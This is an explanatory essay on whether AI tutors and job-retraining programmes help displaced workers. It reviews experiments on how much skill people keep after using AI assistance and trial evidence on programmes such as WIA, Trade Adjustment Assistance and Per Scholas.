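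For this reason, the evidence of harm probably applies to adults better than the evidence of benefit, though neither gives a reliable estimate of the size of the effect. Adults could do less badly than the Turkish pupils if they care more about being able to do the work, or worse, since nobody will test them without AI at the end of each session.

The average benefit of offering an AI tutor depends on how many people use it. Google estimates that 12 hours of Guided Learning raised pupils' scores by 0.38 standard deviations. If 30% of displaced workers did as many hours at home and gained as much, while the rest gained nothing, the average effect of offering the tutor would be roughly 0.11 standard deviations (0.30 × 0.38). Even that may be too high, because it assumes that an hour alone at home helps as much as an hour with a partner and a teacher.

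A programme that only gives people a login should therefore plan for an effect closer to Khanmigo's 0.06 to 0.08 than to the Harvard result. One with fixed hours and an instructor in the room could have a larger effect, but would lose much of the flexibility and low cost that made AI tutors attractive for retraining.

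## What workers can still do when the AI is taken away

Denise's old job, customer support, is one of the best-studied examples of AI at work. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant. Agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and novices and lower-skilled agents resolved 30–34% more, according to Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*. Agents had the assistant when these gains were measured, so the figures don't show what they could do without it.

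Fewer researchers have let adults use AI on work tasks and then tested them without it. Their studies are closer to Denise's situation than studies of school maths are, but most tested participants within minutes of using the AI.

### Consultants who did data science

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues came close to testing the promise of AI retraining, because they asked people to do another occupation's work. In spring 2024 they gave non-technical staff at Boston Consulting Group two of three data-science tasks, each about 90 minutes long: cleaning customer data with Python, interpreting statistical models, and predicting football results. Half had GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it. The others learned to use search engines and programmers' question-and-answer sites.

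Among the 487 consultants who finished, those with AI scored 49 percentage points higher on the coding task than those without it, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 points higher on prediction. On the coding task, the consultants with AI came within 14 points of the firm's own data scientists, who worked without AI, while the consultants without AI were 63 points behind.

Everyone then answered five technical questions, such as how to filter rows of data in Python, without ChatGPT. The two groups did about equally well, so there was almost no carry-over.

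A five-question test is a rough measure of learning, and some questions had little to do with the tasks, such as one asking for the probability of flipping three heads in a row. The consultants had limited time and no particular reason to study. But if much of the 49-point gain had come from learning, some of it should have shown up in their test scores.

Wiles and colleagues still see a way for AI to help workers "reskill". That may be reasonable for a firm that will keep paying for the AI and has data scientists to check the results. Relying on it would be risky for Denise, because a technical interview could show on the first day that she can't do the work without the AI.

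The consultants who had AI also became worse at judging what it could do. Afterwards, they rated GPT-4's chance of solving each of four problems 5 to 10 points higher than the other group did, though it couldn't solve any of them. Newer models can do much more, but a worker who overrates the AI will still miss its mistakes.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a similar result for writing tasks. Wu and colleagues had people use AI to draft texts such as a performance review or a welcoming email. The AI improved their work, but the improvement did not persist when they wrote alone afterwards.

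### Programmers who ran into fewer errors

Shen and Tamkin's experiment tested whether programmers learn a new tool while AI helps them use it. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which was capable of writing the entire solution. The others had only the instructions and web search.

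Immediately afterwards, everyone took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, an effect size of 0.74. Shen and Tamkin describe this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 percentage points.

Carry-over can't be calculated here because the AI group wasn't clearly faster, so there is no reliable gain to divide by. Everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second. A current coding agent could probably do both tasks almost immediately, which would save more time but leave the programmer with even less to do.

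The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of those errors arise only when a person misunderstands how Trio works, so fixing them teaches what the quiz tested. The wide gap is worrying for Denise because finding faults would be most of her new job.

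Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people with AI into six groups by how they used it.

| Use of the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
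| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the last three groups averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These habits were not assigned at random, so the gap doesn't show that Denise only has to ask for explanations. Better programmers may ask better questions, and the group with the highest score had only two people.

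Copying the AI's code more slowly didn't seem to help. Nine people typed it out by hand and nine pasted it in, and the two groups did about equally well on the quiz.

Unlike the Turkish pupils who used an open chatbot, these participants seem to have noticed the problem. People in the AI group rated their own learning lower than people in the other group rated theirs. Some said they had been "lazy" or wished they had paid more attention to how Trio worked.

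Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior engineers. However, 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, and those who worked without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

In the first pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings in the second pilot only reduced this to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and record people's screens. A retraining programme that tests people at home and asks them not to use AI should expect a similar problem.

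### Worse answers and less persistence

People can also do badly without AI because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, which reports three experiments with American adults recruited online. Two used fraction problems and the third used reading-comprehension questions.

Half of the participants had a chat assistant based on GPT-5 beside the problems. It already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 5 to 12 problems, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

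| Experiment | People analysed | Correct without AI, AI group | Correct, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The AI group did better while it had the assistant and worse afterwards, so carry-over was negative in all three experiments.

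Liu and colleagues' first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying. The rule removed about 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI group, which left the control group with stronger people. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a short test taken before the AI was available. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

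There is therefore fairly good evidence that people answered less accurately, but mixed evidence that they gave up more easily. People clearly gave up more easily in the reading experiment, but they were earning a few dollars for about 13 minutes and lost nothing by skipping. Denise would have more reason to persist with a customer's broken laptop.

In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. These people solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Both had scored about the same on the test beforehand, so this comparison is more convincing than the one among the programmers.

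But such comparisons can be misleading. The people who ignored the assistant solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group, even though both groups had practised without AI. Ignoring the assistant can't have taught them anything extra, so the difference must come mostly from the kind of people they were, or from luck. Some of the 11-point advantage of people who asked for hints could have the same causes.

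All of the tests came immediately after the assistant was removed, so they can't show whether a person did poorly because they were annoyed at losing it or because they hadn't learned to divide fractions. Only the annoyance might fade by the next day.

### A small gain among Argentine adults

Cruces and colleagues found a more encouraging result when they tested 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 in late 2025. Each read an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business such as a cafeteria, worked out the cause from a short report and wrote a reply proposing a solution. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1. After sending the reply, everyone had to state the cause again and answer two multiple-choice questions without AI.

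The researchers compared people who had completed at least half of a degree or other course after high school with people who had less education.

| Education | Gain with AI | Gain afterwards without AI | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1.24 SD | 0.17 SD | 0.14 |
| Higher | 0.83 SD | 0.07 SD (could be chance) | 0.09 |

SD stands for standard deviations. The carry-over figures are rough because the task and the follow-up questions were different tests with different scales.

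The AI also hid a difference in ability. Among people who worked without it, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher on the task, compared with 0.14 among people who used it. On the follow-up questions, the gap among people who had used AI was 0.20. An employer who judged applicants by work they had done with AI could miss a difference that matters when AI isn't available.

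The gain of 0.17 may overstate what people learned. It came entirely from the question about the cause of the problem, which many of them had just asked the AI. Remembering that answer for a few minutes is much easier than diagnosing the next problem, so Cruces and colleagues avoid calling the result learning. But they also suspect that about 13% of the control group secretly used AI, which would make the true effect of using it somewhat larger than these figures.

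Among participants who asked the AI for help with most of the task, those who spent longer than average on it retained more. Their replies were as good as those of participants who rushed, but they scored about 0.67 standard deviations higher on the follow-up questions. The difference remained when the researchers accounted for education, age and work experience, but they couldn't account for how much each person cared about doing well.

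### Doctors who already had the skill

The participants in these experiments used the AI for a few hours at most, and the researchers mainly wanted to know whether they had learned anything new. Studying doctors who perform colonoscopies can show whether people lose a skill they already have. These doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

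In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The clinics used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived with those in the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience.

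Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did on days without AI. The plausible range for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

At least one other change at these clinics could also help explain the result, though. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They then performed almost twice as many of the examinations being studied as before. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have had less time for each patient.

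Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline in adenoma detection. They point out that the later group included more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. But the records lacked a reason for 37% of the examinations, which makes it hard to tell how similar the two groups of patients were.

Another reason for doubt is that the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which is also below the 28.4% from before the software arrived. In a review of 20 randomised trials, such software raised detection by about 8 percentage points. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI couldn't make up for it, but a change in the patients seems a simpler explanation. The drop could also be due to chance.

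The decline was largest where detection had been highest. At one clinic, the detection rate fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7%. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%. Very high rates tend to fall back towards the average even if nothing has changed, so part of the drop may have occurred because detection was unusually high in the autumn.

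*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible cause of the fall in detection. Data from similar clinics without AI over the same months would have helped rule out most of these causes. If detection had fallen there too, the software could hardly have been responsible.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, some done before they had AI, some while they used it, and some after they gave it up. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

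| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors seem to have kept 4.4 points of a 7.6-point gain, a carry-over of 0.58. But three of them, who had started with below-average detection rates, did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase, so the final average gives more weight to the doctors who were already finding more polyps. Pedersen and colleagues also accounted for which doctor did each examination. Compared with the period before AI, the odds of finding a polyp were then 37% higher with AI but only 3% higher after it was taken away. Carry-over on this measure is roughly 0.1, and the remaining gain could easily be due to chance.

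This is mildly reassuring about losing skill but disappointing about learning, since the less experienced doctors might have improved from practice alone in the 17 months or so that separated the first and last phases on average. Without a group that never used AI, the trial can't show whether the software slowed their learning or they had already reached a plateau.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. In Poland, the doctors still used AI on other days, and they may have become less watchful on days without it. In Norway, the doctors had stopped using AI and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. If so, Denise might do worse on the day her employer's AI breaks down than in a job that never had one.

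Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for about three years after software for detecting adenomas arrived and found that their detection rates without it did not fall. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, and weaker ones showed no clear change. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this "a reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years.

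### Why some people keep more than others

| Study | Time with the AI | Test without it | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues, consultants | About 3 hours | Same session | About 0 |
| Shen and Tamkin, programmers | Up to 35 minutes | Immediately | Not calculable, but scores were lower |
| Liu and colleagues, online participants | Under 15 minutes | Immediately | Negative |
| Cruces and colleagues, less educated adults | About 10 minutes | Immediately | 0.14 |
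| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors | About 3 months | On days without AI | No gain to carry over |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | About 100 examinations | Over the following months | About 0.1 |

Experience explains some of the pattern. Beginners usually gain most while they have the AI, because it supplies what they lack, so they also have the most to lose when it is taken away. Experienced people can fall back on what they knew before. But experience doesn't seem to help much when the task is new, as the programmers with seven years of experience found. Denise has spent nine years calming angry customers and would probably keep that skill whatever software she used, but she has no practice at diagnosing network faults.

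Old skills can also fade without use. Trattner cites research that found airline pilots get worse at skills they rarely practise, especially mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures. Denise may have this problem a few years into the job if the help desk's AI handles all the routine faults and she sees only the unusual ones.

Asking for explanations rather than finished answers probably helps too, but less than the raw comparisons suggest. The programmers, the fraction solvers and the Argentine adults all chose how to use the AI, and the fraction experiment showed that such choices can reflect large differences between people. The Turkish school trial is better evidence because the researchers assigned the two kinds of help. The tutor that gave hints avoided the harm but produced no gain.

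The kind of explanation may also matter. Trattner describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people recommended exercises with an AI's help. Those who got contrastive explanations, which compared one option with another, did better on their own immediately afterwards than those whose explanations covered only the AI's choice. A similar comparison could show Denise why her first guess about a fault was wrong, which is more useful than a correct diagnosis she never had to think about.

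That suggests another possible explanation, that people learn when they try something and then get feedback. The programmers without AI did this each time they ran their code. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with fractions, anyone who submitted a wrong answer saw the correct solution, but people who copied from the assistant rarely had a mistake to learn from.

Yet the programmers with the lowest scores, at 24%, also got plenty of feedback. They ran their code, showed the AI what had gone wrong and let it fix the code. So trying a task and getting feedback isn't enough if learners don't correct their own mistakes. Similarly, Trattner's experiment on health claims found no advantage in making people commit to a judgement before they saw the AI's.

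What the person does with the mistake seems to matter most. If Denise's next job is to find faults, she needs to spend her practice time finding them, and whether the AI's help comes before or after her attempt matters less. This fits most of these results, but it is still a guess, because none of these researchers randomly assigned people to fix their own errors or have the AI fix them.

Differences between the control groups may explain why the Argentine result was better than the American ones. The fractions control group practised a dozen or so similar problems and saw the solutions to those they got wrong, so people who used AI missed a decent lesson. The Argentine control group worked on one problem and never found out whether its diagnosis was right, while many people with AI saw a good answer. The American experiments are therefore the better guide when an AI tutor would replace a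 good course, and the Argentine experiment is the better guide when workers would otherwise get no training.

How long people used AI doesn't predict how well they did without it. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people did worse after 13 minutes of use, while the Norwegian doctors showed no clear loss after months. But the short-term users were mostly learning or practising something, and the long-term users were trained doctors, so we can't infer much from this comparison about how months of AI use would affect a learner.

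Rani and colleagues came closer to testing this by having people use an AI to check claims over four weeks. According to Trattner, participants judged claims better with the AI's help, but their accuracy before getting help in each session didn't detectably improve. Their accuracy on new claims straight after using the AI declined from week to week. The study had no group without AI, so tiredness or boredom could explain the decline.

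Longer studies are hard to run, and AI companies' usage data can't easily replace them. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that usage records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they are learning, and that controlled experiments can measure learning only on a small scale. An AI company can see that a worker asked about DNS 40 times in March and twice in June, but not whether she learned it or moved to a rival's chatbot.

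None of these researchers chose people because they had lost a job. The consultants and doctors were employed, and so were 78% of the less educated Argentines.

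## What retraining programmes do for jobs and earnings

Denise could pass every test of unassisted skill and still not find work. There are no results on jobs yet from the tutoring trial at Per Scholas, so the best evidence on whether skills lead to work comes from retraining programmes with human teachers. Researchers have run randomised trials of such programmes since the 1970s, and a few of those trials have followed people for about ten years.

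### A small average gain

In a review published by Anthropic in August 2026, independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic economist Maxim Massenkoff combined 56 randomised American studies. On average, offering people a place in a programme raised their employment rate by two to three percentage points and their earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000 per person. Work Shift, citing the full report, gives slightly lower averages of about two points and $800 a year, perhaps because they cover a different period or set of programmes.

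If 60 of every 100 people in a comparison group have jobs, a gain of 2.5 points means that 62 or 63 of every 100 people offered training have jobs. Nearly all of those 62 or 63 would have found work without the offer.

Offering such training to a million displaced workers would cost $13 billion and put 20,000 to 30,000 more of them in work at any one time. Some of the others would earn more as a result, so the money isn't wasted, but Roodman and Massenkoff are right that the training would barely reduce a high unemployment rate. Large programmes haven't done better than small ones. An evaluation of Job Corps, a federal programme for young people, found essentially no effect.

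The trial results may also overstate how much training helps the workforce as a whole. If a trainee gets a help-desk job because of a course, another applicant doesn't get it. The results include the trainee's gain but usually not the other applicant's loss. This matters more if AI displaces many people at once and they compete for the same vacancies.

Most of the people in these trials were young or had low incomes. Their courses lasted about six months on average and prepared them for jobs such as nursing aide, welder or IT support technician. Denise is taking that kind of course, but few of the trainees had worked steadily for nine years beforehand. Roodman and Massenkoff also left out apprenticeships and community colleges, so their averages don't cover every type of retraining.

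### How long the gain has to last

At $1,000 a year, a gain takes 13 years to add up to the $13,000 cost. If it shrinks over time, repayment takes longer or never happens. With a first-year gain of G that shrinks by a fraction f each year, the total after n years is:

Total gain = G × [1 − (1 − f)ⁿ] / f

| First-year gain | Shrinks each year by | Years to repay $13,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0% | 13 |
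| $1,000 | 5% | 21 |
| $1,000 | 10% | Never (the total stops at $10,000) |
| $800 | 0% | 17 |
| $800 | 5% | 33 |
| $5,000 | 10% | 3 |

A steady gain of $1,000 a year would repay the cost by the time Denise was 54. If the gain shrank by 5% a year, she would be 62. If it shrank by more than about 7.7% a year, it would never repay the cost, however long she worked.

Some evidence suggests that the gains fade. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026), an automated news site's summary of the review, reports that programmes built mainly around training raised employment by 2.8 percentage points in the second year and 1.7 points in years three to five. If earnings gains faded equally fast, about 22% a year, a gain starting at $1,000 a year would add up to only about $4,500. But earnings gains can outlast employment gains, because a worker can keep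 a better-paid job after the comparison group has caught up in finding work. The later average may also come from a different mix of trials than the earlier one.

The same summary puts the lifetime earnings gain from these programmes at $14,146, after discounting future earnings because money later is worth less than money now. That is close to the $13,000 cost and fits Roodman and Massenkoff's conclusion that programmes roughly break even. But at a discount rate of 3%, a gain of $1,000 a year would have to last about 19 years to be worth $14,146. Whether average training pays for itself therefore depends on earnings in years that most trials don't cover.

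The government gets back more than half of what it spends, through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. Its net cost is therefore below $6,500 per person, which makes modest programmes easier to defend.

These calculations leave out the wages Denise gives up while she studies. If a six-month course kept her from taking a job at $36,000 a year, she would lose $18,000 in wages, more than the programme costs. Someone with no job offers would lose much less. This is one reason to doubt that averages from people with little work history apply to displaced workers, who can often find some kind of job quickly.

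### Workers who lost steady jobs

Most of displaced workers' losses come from lower pay in their next job, not from time spent unemployed, according to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Retraining therefore has to help them get a better-paying job, which is harder than helping them find any job.

The main federal programme has done poorly on jobs and earnings. Congress passed the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) in 1998, and a very similar law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), replaced it in 2015. Under WIA, someone in Denise's position would go to a local office and first get help with her job search. If that failed, she would get an assessment and a caseworker, and only then a voucher for a short course, usually at a community college. In practice, offices varied widely, and some trained almost everyone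 who registered.

In *Does Federally-Funded Job Training Work?*, Andersson, Holzer and colleagues followed more than 76,000 people in two states who registered for Workforce Investment Act (WIA) services between 1999 and 2005. They compared people who received training with those who received only other WIA services, such as job-search help. Over the next three years, training raised employment and earnings for people in the general adult stream. For dislocated workers, WIA's term for people who had recently lost a job or were about to, the effects were negative throughout in one state, and negative at first but slightly positive later in the other.

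The study by Andersson and colleagues wasn't a randomised trial, so the trained workers may have differed in ways the records missed. For example, caseworkers may have sent people for training because they had worse job prospects. But within each stream, the trained and untrained workers had similar earnings over the three years before they registered. The comparison is also the useful one for a government choosing between paying for a course and paying for more job-search help.

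The Labor Department also ran a randomised evaluation, released in November 2016. Muhlhausen (2017), in *Federal Job Training Fails Again*, concludes from it that federal training was largely ineffective at raising earnings. Muhlhausen wrote for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes much federal spending. A second Heritage article, *So Far, Federal Job-Training Programs Have Been Outright Failures*, adds that people offered the most services were less likely to get health insurance or a pension. Participants also thought their vocational services were unlikely to lead to the occupation they wanted.

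Fifteen months is too soon to call the programmes "outright failures", because a person who spends six of those months in a classroom has had little time to earn more. *What Works?*, by Card, Kluve and Weber, combined more than 200 evaluations from around the world and found that effects were on average close to zero at first but became more positive two to three years after a programme ended. Gains grew more in programmes that taught skills. However, Andersson and colleagues followed dislocated workers for three years and found little improvement, so waiting longer may not be enough for this kind of programme to show gains.

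Many trainees never use what they learned. Perez-Johnson, Moore and Santillano found in 2011 that only about 40% of people with WIA training vouchers got work in the occupation they had trained for. If Denise finishes the IT course and then takes a job at another call centre, her new skill can't raise her pay much, even if she retains it well.

#### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the closest American precedent for a programme aimed at people displaced by AI. It has offered training, income support, relocation money and job-search help to workers who lost jobs to imports or offshoring. Equitable Growth (2026), an American research organisation, reports that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help, although recent studies suggest it did more good than earlier studies indicated.

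The disagreement comes largely from how researchers chose the comparison group. In a national evaluation, Schochet and colleagues matched participants with unemployed workers who had similar records, and found that the participants earned less. In the fourth year after their layoff, only 37% of those who trained were working in the occupation they had trained for. But a factory worker whose whole industry is moving abroad may have far worse prospects than someone with the same age, schooling and past wage who was laid off elsewhere, and matching on records can't remove that difference.

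Workers had to petition the government for the assistance, and some case examiners approved petitions more readily than others. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers who had lenient examiners with workers who had strict ones. If chance largely determines which examiner a worker gets, the two groups should otherwise be similar. Hyman found that the assistance raised earnings.

Hyman's method is more convincing because it doesn't require researchers to measure everything that affects a worker's prospects. But it applies mainly to borderline petitions, since every examiner would approve a clear case. It also measures the effect of the whole package, including income support, which may have helped by giving people time to look for a suitable job even if their courses taught them little.

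Roodman and Massenkoff think the evidence is limited, but that a similar programme would be worth considering for people who can show they lost their jobs to AI. Denise might qualify, since the insurer she worked for replaced its call agents with a chatbot. A graduate who was never hired could not show a job loss, though young people in that position account for most of the measurable damage so far.

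#### Laid-off workers who go to college

Far more adults retrain by enrolling in college than through federal programmes. In autumn 2017, American colleges had 4.5 million undergraduates aged 25 or over. The WIOA adult and dislocated-worker programmes had 1.6 million participants in 2016–17, and only a minority received training.

In Ohio, researchers matched laid-off workers who enrolled in college with similar workers who didn't. The students earned less at first but more a few years later, especially if they moved into a different industry. This is more encouraging than the WIA results, but people who choose college after a layoff may be unusually determined or have savings to live on, and matching can't fully account for those differences.

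### How a sector programme works

The largest gains come from a small group of sector programmes, which screen applicants, work with employers in one industry to train them, and place graduates in jobs there. Work Shift reports that a few have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. The Stochastic Parrot reports that these programmes add about $60,000 to lifetime earnings, more than four times as much as ordinary training programmes.

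Per Scholas, the charity that tested the exam tutor, runs one of the best-studied examples. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) sets out the five parts of an enhanced version that Per Scholas ran as part of WorkAdvance, a trial of sector programmes at four organisations:

1. Staff screen applicants. They look for people who can probably finish the course and do well in IT, but who couldn't easily find a good job without it.
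2. Coaches help with CVs, interviews and problems that might make someone drop out.
3. Instructors teach IT for 15 weeks. Employers help to decide what the course covers.
4. Placement staff use their contacts at those employers to find jobs for graduates.
5. Coaches stay in touch after a graduate starts work, suggest the next job to aim for and help quickly if the first one ends.

Only the third part is mainly teaching. The whole programme cost about $8,000 per person in 2025 dollars, less than the average programme in Roodman and Massenkoff's review.

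Between 2011 and 2013, researchers randomly divided 700 people who had passed the screening into two groups. The first was offered the programme, and the second could use any other training in the community. Most had no job at the start, and their average age was 31. About 79% of the first group finished the training.

| Year after entering the trial | Offered Per Scholas | Control group | Difference |
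|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $40,928 | $35,806 | $5,123 |
| 8 | $41,039 | $35,573 | $5,466 |
| 9 | $41,561 | $39,075 | $2,486 (could be chance) |
| 10 | $44,765 | $42,794 | $1,971 (could be chance) |

Over ten years, people offered a place earned about $42,000 more than the control group, roughly five times the cost of the programme. In an earlier trial with 443 people, earnings were 32% higher in the second year, but there was no clear gain over the first two years combined because participants earned less during the training.

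The smaller differences in years nine and ten may mean that the control group was catching up. They could also be noise, because people's earnings spread further apart as they get older, which makes later estimates less precise. Either way, the programme had repaid its cost long before then.

The earnings gain came from better jobs rather than higher employment. In the third year, 81% of the Per Scholas group were employed, compared with 75% of the control group, but from the fifth year onwards the difference was close to zero. J-PAL (2022), a research centre specialising in randomised trials, found the same pattern across sector programmes. A programme that reports only how many graduates have work could therefore miss most of its benefit.

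Other sector programmes have also had lasting effects. Straight Talk on Evidence's *Not All Program Effects Fade* (2019) describes Project QUEST, which trained low-income workers for healthcare jobs and raised their earnings for at least nine years. The programme required full-time study so that people would finish sooner. Arnold Ventures' *Employment and Welfare* reports large gains over seven years in a multi-site trial of Year Up, a programme for low-income young adults.

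These results are good evidence that training can work, but they may not apply to Denise. People in the earlier Per Scholas trial had earned an average of $10,833 in the year before it. Suppose Denise earned $42,000 at the insurer. If she went on to earn as much as the average person offered the programme, she would still be making slightly less than $42,000 seven or eight years later. A wage that greatly improves a low-income worker's life might only restore Denise's old income. The gap would be wider for better-paid professionals, and Roodman and Massenkoff note that such workers may need years of retraining to recover their old incomes.

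### Screening and failed copies

Per Scholas and three other leading programmes accept only about one in five applicants, according to The Stochastic Parrot. The researchers randomised people after this screening, so both groups had passed it, and picking stronger applicants doesn't alone explain the gain. But the trials can't show how much the rejected applicants would have gained.

Suppose 1,000 displaced workers apply, 200 get in, and each of the 200 earns $5,000 more a year as a result. The average gain across all 1,000 is then $1,000 a year, the same as the average gain per place in the 56 trials. A government could accept everyone, but the gain per person might fall sharply if many couldn't follow the course or employers stopped trusting the programme's recommendations.

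Employers probably value that trust. A help-desk manager who has hired six good technicians from Per Scholas has a reason to interview a seventh. Part of the programme's effect may come from assuring employers that a person with a patchy work history is reliable, rather than from teaching that person more than another course would. If so, the same certificate from an unknown provider would help a job seeker less.

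Screening can also work against someone like Denise. She would probably cope with the course, but staff might decide that nine years of steady work make her likely to find a job without it. That would be a sensible use of limited places, but it would leave her with the less effective public programmes.

Attempts to copy successful programmes have often failed. The Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California, had impressive early results, but The Stochastic Parrot reports that none of the sites that copied it did as well. In WorkAdvance, all four organisations followed the same five-part model, but their results closely tracked how much experience they had running sector programmes, and Per Scholas, the most experienced, did best.

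Roodman and Massenkoff think this is because a programme needs years to build relationships with employers and learn to track which skills they want. That seems more likely than a flaw in the written model, since the WorkAdvance organisations all had the same model. Failed copies also suggest that some of the original programmes succeeded partly because of luck or an unusually good local job market. Researchers tend to copy the programmes with the best results, which in any group of trials are partly due to luck.

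Per Scholas has expanded to other cities, but both of its completed earnings trials took place in the Bronx. A trial outside New York is under way. Its results matter more than those of another Bronx trial would, because a government that wants to retrain displaced workers across a country needs to know whether Per Scholas can make its methods work in other places.

Year Up's results at several sites suggest that a programme can grow within one organisation. Letting an experienced provider open new branches may therefore work better than giving its handbook to other providers. AEI's *Expanding Economic Opportunities Through Evidence-Based Sector Training* recommends documenting what successful programmes do, copying them closely and providing stable funding. The review for Anthropic recommends rapidly expanding one leading programme for a specific group of workers and measuring the results,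 which would test both the method and how fast it can grow.

### Jobs in the industry people trained for

Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, looked for what distinguishes programmes with large effects. They could learn little from trials alone, because fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 US job training programmes have had one. They therefore used income tax records covering every American adult from 1999 to 2025, linked to records of 105,216 training participants.

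They trained a machine-learning model to predict later earnings from work history, age, neighbourhood and other characteristics, using data on people who hadn't taken part. The model then predicted what each trainee would have earned without the programme, and this prediction is the "digital twin". The programme's estimated effect is the difference between actual and predicted earnings, further adjusted for who tends to enrol.

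Trainees may be more motivated than other people with the same tax records. Chetty and colleagues accept that this could bias their estimates, so they checked the estimates against the results of 37 randomised trials. The estimates closely matched the trials, with a typical error about as large as that of the trials themselves and 60% smaller than with older methods. They used the size of the remaining errors to judge how uncertain their estimates were for programmes without a trial.

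The effects varied widely by place and year, even within one programme, so a good result in the Bronx in 2012 is weak evidence about a different branch today. Gains were largest where more participants got jobs in the industry they had trained for, and they lasted even after people left their first job.

This fits the evidence that most trainees with WIA vouchers never worked in the occupation they had studied for. It may also explain why contacts with better employers could have a lasting effect. After a year on a help desk, Denise can show the next employer that experience, and she doesn't need Per Scholas to introduce her again.

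But nobody assigned placement rates at random. A branch might place more graduates because local IT firms are growing, and those firms might also pay more. It might also admit people who were already likely to do well for reasons the tax records don't capture. Chetty also leads Opportunity Capital, an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes. The link between placement and earnings is plausible enough to act on, but a trial that gave extra placement help to randomly chosen graduates would be better evidence that placement raises earnings.

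### What cheaper teaching could pay for

An AI tutor could take over much of the third part of the Per Scholas model and some of the second, such as interview practice. But it can't persuade a local hospital to interview graduates or give the hospital a reason to trust them. The exam tutor raised certification rates in a programme that already had screening, coaches and contacts with employers. A government that bought only the tutor would get what ordinary training programmes already provide, and those programmes raise earnings by about $1,000 a year.

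*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) similarly found that WIOA had largely failed to make workers more resilient to automation. It recommends that governments support apprenticeships and partnerships with employers. Its criticism applies only to WIOA as it now operates.

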